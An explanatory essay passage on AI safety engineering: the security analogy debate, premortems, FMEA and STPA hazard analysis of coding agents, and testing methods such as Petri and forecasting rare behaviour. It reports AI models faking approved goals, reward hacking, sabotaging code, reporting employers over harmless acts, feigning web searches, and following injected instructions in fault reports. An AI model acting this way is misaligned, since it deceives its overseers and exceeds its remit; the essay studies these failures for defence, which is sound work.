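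This overstates the difference, because a bridge also has to stand in every wind and under every load it is likely to meet. The more important difference is that someone can deliberately search for inputs that make a program fail, whereas wind does not target a bridge's weakest bolt. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, and at a billion random inputs a second, the program would run for about 10²²⁹¹ seconds before hitting one, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

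The same applies to an AI that searches for a high score. Anyone who claims that maximising a score U will lead to result x is claiming that U(x) ≥ U(y) for every other result y the AI can reach. Schmidhuber's suggestion was such a claim, and a single counterexample refuted it.

A longer search is more likely to find a rare flaw, so the argument is strongest for powerful optimisers. It does not establish whether a particular trained model is a powerful optimiser.

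### Whether trained models fit the analogy

A commenter on Arbital's article accepted the argument as it applies to systems that maximise what their designers specified, and thought it sensible to assume that "your maximizers might maximize really well". But designers may also train a system for X and get one that pursues another goal, Y, that happened to go along with X during training. The commenter agreed that this is a real problem, but thought Yudkowsky had only asserted that it resembles security.

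Yudkowsky replied that designers get Y by default. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people have no explicit drive to do so and need technical training even to understand the idea. He linked this to security because a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y could deliberately behave as if it were pursuing X. Designers who have closed the gaps they know of between X and Y are then like a programmer who has fixed only the known security holes.

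The reply depends on the system hiding that it pursues Y. If it pursues Y openly, its makers have a fair chance of noticing, and the problem looks more like ordinary distribution shift. If it conceals Y, every test pits the tester against the system. In the Anthropic experiment, a model learned to exploit loopholes and then pretended to have goals its makers would approve of. This shows that training can produce such pretence, but not that it usually does.

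Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejected the analogy more broadly, arguing that deep learning is unlike computer security. Gradient descent adjusts a model's numbers in small steps that each reduce its error on the training examples. The model does not choose those steps, and nothing in the procedure requires it to want a low error. A reader's summary of Pope's post gives the example of a model trained to predict people's preferences. Yudkowsky worried that it would try to make people easier to predict. Pope answered that predicting is something the model does, not something it wants, just as people see without making good eyesight their main aim in life.

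Pope also thought that evolution was a poor guide to machine learning. Evolution changes genes, which only indirectly affect what a brain learns, whereas engineers train the whole model directly. This difference weakens Yudkowsky's example of human beings, though direct training can still produce goals that nobody intended.

Pope added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. A reader of Pope's post replied that it helps to raise children who are intelligent and think for themselves.

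Security depends on how a system handles inputs that someone has chosen, and trained models handle these much worse than they handle accidental damage. Other sceptics point out that deleting some of a neural network's numbers at random usually does little harm, while changing one bit can crash a program, but this only shows robustness against accidents. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play, and users keep finding prompts that make chatbots break their rules.

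These cases show that models need protection from attackers, but not that models behave like attackers. Reward hacking is better evidence that they do. In Gui's tests, for example, coding models searched an entire disk for an answer. Those models were working as agents, so Pope's objection seems strong for a model that only predicts, but weaker once developers have trained that model to complete tasks and given it tools.

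In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the more general complaint that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The security analogy has the same limit. It can help a team decide what to look for, but only experiments on trained systems can show how often the problem occurs.

### What the caution costs

Treating every odd failure as a serious bug takes time that a team could spend on something else. The commenter on Arbital's article argued that the choice is often between two ways of failing. One safety scheme might have a weakness that a clever AI could exploit, while another might make AI a hundred times as expensive, so nobody would use it. The commenter preferred to find affordable schemes first and become stricter later, and guessed that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography.

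Yudkowsky acknowledged that robust systems take longer to build and have to do less. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to his dialogue, his security expert estimates that making a new kind of system robust takes at least 50 percent more development time or two more years, whichever is less. The character calls this a very optimistic lower bound but offers no data for it. In the dialogue, OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code.

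According to the same dialogue, fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for many products, such as those that handle no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. But Yudkowsky rejected adding robustness at the end. Every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that interacts with it.

The "logistic curve" in the title describes how the benefit of extra effort depends on a project's starting chance of success. Suppose good advice multiplies the odds of success by five. A project with odds of one to a million goes from a 0.0001 percent chance of success to 0.0005 percent, while a project with a 15 percent chance goes to about 47 percent. On this model, a safety adviser does the most good in a team that is already fairly careful, and very little in one whose leader refuses to think about failure.

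The disagreement about whether looking for unusual flaws is worth the effort is smaller than it looks. A researcher sketching ideas does little harm by leaving such a flaw for later, since nobody is relying on the sketch. Waiting is riskier once a system controls money or equipment. But a sketch can turn into a product without anyone deciding to start stricter checks, so a team that postpones them should at least write down when they will begin.

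### Whether imagining failure helps

The *premortem*, an exercise used in business, also presumes failure, and researchers have tested it in experiments. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how it works. After a team has heard the plan for a project, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to improve the plan.

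Klein wanted to make it safe for people to voice doubts. In one session on software for planning military air campaigns, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

For evidence, Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. People often repeat this figure, but Klein misdescribed it. According to Collins's research review, *The premortem*, participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons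 were, so the study doesn't show that people identified reasons more accurately.

A team that lists 13 possible causes instead of 10 gains nothing if the extra three are far-fetched. A longer list might include the one cause that everyone would otherwise have missed, but the 1989 figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Klein co-wrote this study of his own method. Also, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident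 before.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for handling a university security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between groups and individuals, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

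The most relevant experiment for engineers is a 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, described by Collins. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics then rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the unlikely, severe problems that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This is much better support for the premortem than the 30 percent figure, although there were only about 20 teams and all of them worked on the same plan.

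Premortems can also lead people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Gandhi (2021) reported this effect in *Problems with Premortems*, a poster with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, which covered four studies with 2,345 participants who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced the participants' confidence but made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals with personal goals, so the effect may be weaker in a team whose manager has to revise a plan. Still, an AI team that blames its imagined failure on malicious users may never question its own reward function.

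Organisations that use premortems tend to speak well of them. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, and reports that the method greatly improved how project teams identify risks. This is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment because the site was reviewing its own practice.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who had used premortems in government, warned that the results could leak, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. So they held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may help people speak freely, but it leaves outside reviewers with nothing to examine. An AI team that wants both frank discussion and outside review could record each imagined failure without naming the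 person who suggested it.

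## Finding hazards before the system is built

A premortem finds only the failures its participants happen to imagine. A *hazard analysis* is a structured search for hazards and their causes. Engineers work from a description of the system and ask a fixed set of questions about every part or command, including the ones nobody is worried about. Because they need only a description, they can start before there is anything to test, when the design is still easy to change.

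Researchers who want to apply hazard analysis to AI have concentrated on two methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts look for ways each part of a system could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for circumstances in which each command from a person or machine could lead to harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it as a sequence of steps:

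1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the *failure modes*, meaning the ways it could go wrong. It might not happen at all, happen only in part, go too far or do something unintended.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity, S, from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, O, from 1 to 10.
5. Describe the controls that might catch the failure and score detection, D. A score of 1 means that they will very probably catch it, and 10 means that they will very probably miss it.
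6. Multiply the scores to get the *risk priority number*, S × O × D, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent change a live service, and one of the agent's functions is to update the database. The agent might delete customers' records by mistake. The team scores this 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for a total of 9 × 3 × 7 = 189. The agent might also write dates in the log in a hard-to-read format. This would be minor but constant, so the team scores it 3 × 9 × 7, which is also 189.

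The method therefore gives a grave, rare failure the same priority as a trivial, frequent one. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 9 may be thousands of times worse than a severity of 3. If the deletion would cost £1 million and happen once in ten years, its expected cost is £100,000 a year. If the date format wastes £20 of staff time every day, it costs £7,300 a year.

Better monitoring can make the ranking worse. If a new alarm lowers the detection score for the deletion from 7 to 5, the deletion's number falls to 135 and the date format moves above it, even though noticing a deletion does not bring the records back. A team can avoid this by first dealing with every failure above a chosen severity, whatever its number.

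The scores also require estimates that AI teams often can't make. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that for some ethical and social concerns, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

FMEA began as a way to make systems reliable, so it works best when harm starts with a failure. Analysts can easily miss harm that occurs when every part works, as in the coding tasks whose answers leaked through Git. An analyst could list "the old commits contain the answer" as a failure mode, but would not think of it by going through Git's functions one by one.

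### The steps of STPA

STPA grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), her central insight was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that each work as designed.

The method has four steps, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out in detail.

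Analysts begin with the *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* reports a blunter definition from an MIT workshop: "anything a stakeholder would be pissed off about". The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses and write a *constraint* that rules out each one. If the hazard is that an agent has more access than its task requires, the constraint is that the agent must have only the access its task requires. They can add another constraint in case the hazard occurs anyway, such as that extra access must be detected and withdrawn before the agent uses it.

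Next, they draw the *control structure*. A *controller* is a person, team or program that gives commands and receives *feedback*, which is information about what it controls. Each controller bases its commands on a *process model*, its picture of the current state of things. Many accidents start when this model is wrong or out of date.

In the third step, they ask of every command whether it could lead to a hazard if:

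- nobody gives it;
- somebody gives it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Whether a command is safe depends on the context. Halting an agent is usually the cautious choice, but halting it halfway through a database change can leave the data inconsistent.

Finally, they look for causes, each of which suggests a change to the design. The controller may have accurate feedback and still decide badly, or the feedback may be wrong, late or missing. Sometimes the controller gives the right command, but it never arrives or the system doesn't respond to it.

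### A coding agent on a live service

Suppose a company runs an online booking service for medical clinics and wants a coding agent to fix faults and add features while patients are using the service. The company wants to prevent two losses: patients missing care because the service loses their bookings or stops working, and strangers reading patients' records.

Three hazards could lead to these losses:

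- *Unchecked change.* All patients depend on a change that nobody and nothing independent of the agent has checked.
- *Excess access.* The agent can read or alter data that its current task does not require.
- *No way back.* The company can't restore the bookings to their last correct state.

Stating the opposite of each hazard gives three constraints. Every change needs an independent check before it reaches all patients, the agent's access must match its task, and the company must always be able to restore the bookings. These are only goals, and the rest of the analysis looks for ways the company could fail to meet them.

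The control diagram has three controllers:

- An *engineer* gives the agent its tasks, grants and revokes its access, and can halt it. The engineer also approves releases and can order a return to the previous version.
- The *agent* edits code, runs database commands and submits releases.
- A *release program* tries each approved release on 5 percent of patients, extends it to everybody, or restores the previous version.

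In the other direction, the engineer gets the agent's written summary, the test results and an alarm if the error rate rises. The agent gets the output of its own commands, and the release program gets only the error rate. Drawing this already reveals a gap, because the engineer can learn about the state of the database only from the agent's summary.

The diagram has twelve commands, with four questions about each, for a total of 48. Here is one unsafe command of each type, with a cause and the design constraint that follows from it.

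| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard | Cause | Design constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The engineer does not revoke the agent's access to patients' records when a task ends. | Excess access | The task page shows "complete" but does not list the access that remains. | Access expires when the task ends, and the engineer has to renew it for further work. |
| Given | The engineer approves a release that lets one clinic read another's records. | Unchecked change | The engineer relies on the agent's explanation and on tests that the agent wrote. | The release program blocks approval until tests that the agent can't edit confirm that clinics can't read one another's records. |
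| Wrong order | The agent deletes the old table of bookings before the copy to a new table has finished. | No way back | The copy runs in the background and returns "OK" when it starts. The agent treats this as completion. | The database rejects the deletion until a separate program has compared the two tables and successfully restored a backup. |
| Stopped too soon | The release program ends the 5 percent trial after ten minutes, before the overnight job that sends reminders has run. | Unchecked change | The program measures trials in minutes and gets no feedback about which jobs have run. | A trial continues until every scheduled job has run and a separate program has checked the results. |

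None of these rows involves a broken part. The copy command, for instance, returns "OK" under exactly the conditions described in its manual. Only one of the four unsafe commands comes from the agent, so a company that tested the agent alone would probably miss the other three. A more capable agent would not lengthen the ten-minute trial.

Making access expire automatically is a stronger constraint than the tests on clinics' records, because the company no longer relies on a busy engineer remembering to revoke it. The tests catch one kind of leak, and the next release may contain another.

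Each constraint also changes the diagram, so the analysts have to repeat their questions. Access that expires at the wrong moment could interrupt a database change and leave some bookings in neither table. The team might then require each change to finish or undo itself completely before the access ends. The separate program that compares the tables is also a new controller, so the analysts have to ask what happens if it permits a deletion too early.

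### What practitioners made of the methods

A study by Rismani and colleagues bears on whether AI teams would use either method. In the summer of 2022, they interviewed 30 people at six companies, all of whom assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers asked the participants how they worked, then showed them FMEA and STPA and asked for their first reactions.

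The participants strongly agreed that both FMEA and STPA would add structure to work that was often improvised. At some companies, product teams could opt out of ethics reviews. Many participants liked FMEA's ordered steps but noticed that it gives little help with how people and the system interact. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what those people value. An ethicist warned that STPA's arrows would not fully capture the complicated social relations they represent.

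Participants also expected resistance. Both methods take time, and several described pressure to launch quickly. One product manager thought a company would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Participants were less familiar with STPA than with FMEA, and wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before they would try it.

These are the opinions of people who mostly had not used the methods on AI. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to make many of the changes resulting from an analysis. Rismani and colleagues also mention that Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

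### Both methods on one system

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried both methods on a text-to-image system, which produces pictures from written descriptions. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems, and published sources. They applied each method at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and using the finished tool to plan a film. Each of the six analyses took the lead author about 10 to 12 hours.

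| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe commands found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because failure modes and unsafe commands are different units, and Rismani and colleagues did not try to list them all. What each method found is more informative.

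They used FMEA to go through the steps for cleaning the training data. They realised that the step that removes non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The finished tool would then work less well for artists from those groups. They knew of no earlier discussion of this failure. Going through the steps was useful here because the filter looks harmless, and people would be unlikely to test the finished model for missing slang.

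With STPA, they found the same problem with new words, as well as problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use. At the next stage, the diagram showed no feedback from the filter on finished images to the product team, so that team could keep adjusting the image model without learning what the filter was blocking. An FMEA of the filters could easily miss this because each filter might be working well.

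The comparison has weaknesses. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other. No author had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues also had no list of the system's real failures, so they could only compare their findings with published discussions. A fairer trial would give the same system to separate teams and record which later incidents each had foreseen.

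Even so, the results support dividing the work. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who know a process well do the FMEA and people with a view of the whole system do the STPA. They would start STPA earlier, because how teams and components interact is often harder to change than a single component. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, likewise found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

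### Loss of control inside an AI company

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own code. They focused on *loss of control*, which they defined as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They chose STPA over FMEA because FMEA lists failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that emerge from how components interact.

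Carlucci and colleagues based the study's fictional company on risk reports, safety policies and other public documents, and assumed it already had monitoring, code review and restricted environments for its agents. Their control diagram shows a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, and seven commands that pass between them.

One of the unsafe commands Carlucci and colleagues identified is that the safety team shuts down an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The cause may be a slow approval procedure or a warning that sits in a queue. OpenAI had reported that its monitor reviewed internal coding sessions within 30 minutes, and an agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 180 in that time. Carlucci and colleagues derived the constraint that if the agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem, the system has to slow it down or hold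 back its output.

Shutting down the agent can also fail in less obvious ways. If shutdown depends on the agent's process closing itself, a process that has stopped responding can delay it indefinitely. The agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops. A team can foresee both problems without knowing what goals the model has or whether it is deceptive.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In one, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), they compared what published policies require with who is responsible for doing it. The public documents named an officer who could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict a model. They acknowledge that a company may have assigned this authority without publishing it.

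The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. In the study's model, a single policy function sets the rules for access, code review and monitoring. A company in a hurry may relax all three over the same few months, so the safeguards can fail together. Even careful reviewers with plenty of time may also read the agent's explanation before its code and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

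None of this shows how often such failures happen. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational records and did not confirm any of the hazards in a real company. They declined to rank the hazards because a ranking would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. A company can use their list to decide what to check in its own systems.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A full STPA is tedious, and even the small booking service produced 48 questions. Language models can draft answers quickly, so researchers have begun to use them for this. Carlucci and colleagues had a model generate about 250 scenarios for their unsafe commands and another copy of it sort the scenarios into roughly 30 general types. They checked the results themselves and warned that a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

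In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues described a more elaborate tool. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip any, even in a long table.

The thoroughness of the analysis still depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on descriptions of an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. With the same instructions, GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. A longer list may contain more mistakes as well as more hazards, but with a fourfold difference between models, a company can't show that it was careful just by saying it ran the tool. Repeated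 runs of one model gave fairly similar counts, so a team that used only GPT-4o could easily assume from its consistent results that it had found all the hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included models that invent safety standards, analyses that nobody can trace back to a prompt, and reports that go out with known errors. They turned these hazards into rules, some for the model and some for the software around it. The software logs every call to the model and runs eight automatic checks, including ones for vague requirements and unverified standards. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a report for distribution unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the check.

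The rules for the model raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as citing a made-up standard. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. But Tetteh and colleagues wrote the scoring rubric themselves, and no practising safety engineer had scored the same answers.

The automatic checks mostly test the form of an analysis. The requirement "the controller shall issue a warning within 200 milliseconds" passes a check for vagueness even if the driver needs the warning within 50. One model also returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". An auditor can trace these entries, but a hurried reader could mistake them for considered judgements.

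A more serious weakness is that the program creates an entry for every command in the control structure, but the model drew that structure. If the model leaves out a controller, the program will create no entries for it, and every box will still be filled in. For now, Tetteh and colleagues want a qualified person to review the results. That person's time is probably best spent checking the diagram before anyone reads the 183 unsafe commands.

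### What the diagram leaves out

Human analysts have the same problem. The diagram of the booking service shows an engineer, an agent and a release program, but no patients or outsiders. If the agent reads fault reports that anyone can submit, somebody could submit one with instructions to copy patients' records to another address, and the agent might follow them. None of the 48 questions covers this, because the diagram has no arrow from the public to the agent, so a careful team could answer them all correctly and still launch a dangerous service.

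Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different diagrams from the same documents and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to let other people inspect the analysts' judgements. This is useful only if somebody does inspect them. Some judgements in the paper's own tables are worth questioning. For example, the tables link a needless shutdown of a well-behaved agent to the hazard that safeguards do not match the model's abilities, but it is hard to see how the shutdown would cause that mismatch.

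The wording of a description can matter too. Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool three descriptions of itself with the same components. A weaker pair of models mentioned three of eight rules for running such a tool safely when given the usual 227-word description, and all eight when given a 490-word version. The scoring program looked for particular words, so part of the gain may have come from a longer text having more chances to match. Still, analysts can't find a hazard in a component that nobody has described, and one scientist in the 2022 interviews said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to "write down a model of the entire system".

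FMEA and STPA are also harder to apply to general-purpose models, because both methods start from what a system is for, and a large language model has no fixed list of uses. Several interview participants doubted that either method could work for such models. In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the user was a filmmaker working for a client. An analysis of someone making a fake news photograph would need different losses and a different diagram. Examining the model's internals doesn't help much either, because its abilities aren't divided into separate parts that an analyst could list.

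The usual reply is to analyse the whole system in which the model is used. Snover (2026), in *Chatbots*, treats safety as a property of a system, not of a model. A summary of his argument from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a fellow, quotes his advice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." On this view, the company should analyse the booking service, including its engineer, clinics and patients. That service does have a purpose, and the company can say what the service must never do.

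This reply works well for a company that uses a model for a particular purpose. Some constraints don't require a list of uses. For example, if an agent's access expires at the end of each task, that limit also applies to tasks nobody has thought of.

It works less well for the company that makes the model. Thousands of other companies may build services on the model, and many will never do a hazard analysis. If training has given the model a general flaw, such as the emergent misalignment that surprised Betley's team, each of those companies must guard against a fault it can't see and didn't cause. The developer is much better placed to find the flaw and fix it once.

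The developer can still analyse its own commands, such as releasing, updating or withdrawing a model. Of these, an update is the most likely to affect everyone else's analysis. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change overnight with an update, while its monitors remain tuned to the old version. In STPA's terms, the developer has given a command without the companies downstream receiving the feedback they need. Those companies could ask for notice of every update and keep the old model running until they have repeated their checks on the new one.

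## Testing for behaviour nobody predicted

Testing can reveal behaviour that hazard analysis misses, because testers run the system itself, while analysts can only ask about what is in their diagram. But testers still have to choose which situations to test and notice when something has gone wrong, so they can miss an unanticipated behaviour if their tests never trigger it or nobody is checking for it.

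### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team runs a system n times and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, then, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

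After 300 clean runs, the system could still fail once in every 100 uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and at that rate a service that handles ten million requests a day could still fail ten times a day. These rates are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

The rule also depends on conditions that AI tests often do not meet. Running the same 100 prompts 30,000 times each is less informative than running three million different prompts. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. And if the team retrains the model after finding a fault, the earlier failure-free runs tested a model it no longer plans to release.

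Most importantly, the bound covers only situations like those in the test. If the company with the clinic booking service tried its coding agent on three million ordinary fault reports, it would learn almost nothing about how the agent would respond to a report that contains hidden instructions to copy patients' records.

### Probing by people and by models

One way to find unusual situations is to have people deliberately search for ones where a model misbehaves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents in experimental scenarios. One such case refutes a claim that a model never does something, but it is little evidence of how often the model does it.

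Building these scenarios by hand is slow because someone has to invent the setting, write the files and tools, and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short description of what to try. An *auditor* model then plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A *judge* model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. One description supplied with Petri has the auditor communicate only in up and down arrows, a situation that few hazard analysts would think of.

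Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 descriptions. In some scenarios, a model working for a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing in its files, and some models tried to report the company to outsiders. The researchers then replaced the wrongdoing with acts that the scenarios made clear were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Some models still tried to report the company. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the narrative pattern. If the tests had included only real wrongdoing, a tester might have thought the models' judgement was good.

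Secretive remarks in the files, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on reporting in only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers had expected the remarks to make models in general more likely to report the company.

Petri still depends on people for its starting ideas, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. So it mostly widens the search around something a person has already thought of. The models that run it also make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test about 10 percent of the time when it was the auditor, and GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did.

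Petri's scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not failure rates. Each model in the trial produced 555 transcripts. If all 555 were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the failure rate. That bound would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because the auditor, unlike most customers, steers the conversation towards trouble.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, including some in which several agents could collude. For the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people would see the results as neutral. This helps people trust the results, but someone still has to think of what to test.

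### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test that records only whether a model failed leaves out how likely it was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have been almost certain to refuse, or it may have had a 1 percent chance of answering. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger number of requests.

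They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a given unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour was producing a specific sentence, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it, without sampling answers until the sentence appeared. For broader behaviours, they had to sample many answers to the same prompt.

Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that these highest values follow a regular pattern under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score should fall linearly as that score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in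 a test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

As a made-up example, suppose the probability for the worst prompt is 10⁻ᵏ, where k is typically 6 for the worst of 100 prompts and 4 for the worst of 1,000. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies k by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | k | Chance of the unwanted answer from the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
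| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A team that asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 prompts, an attacker could expect to find one that works after about 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including ones with only 100 test prompts, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method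 that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This advantage is important because underestimates give developers false confidence.

They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99 percent. A team that looked only for prompts that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

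The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The team also has to specify a behaviour before measuring its probability. The method can therefore show that a known behaviour is more common than a clean test suggests, but it can't discover one that nobody has thought of.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's answer to this problem is to start from what users have already done. It described an early version in 2025 under the name *production evaluations*. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out a fuller method:

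1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

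Nobody has to guess what might trigger a failure, because users' conversations supply the situations.

The method's best discovery is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a passage from its 2025 account quoted by the forum user Jayjader. Calculator hacking later made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use. It was new in that model, but it appeared when GPT-5.1 continued users' earlier conversations with GPT-5. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search after the release, so they could only say that it would have caught the problem in time, and this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

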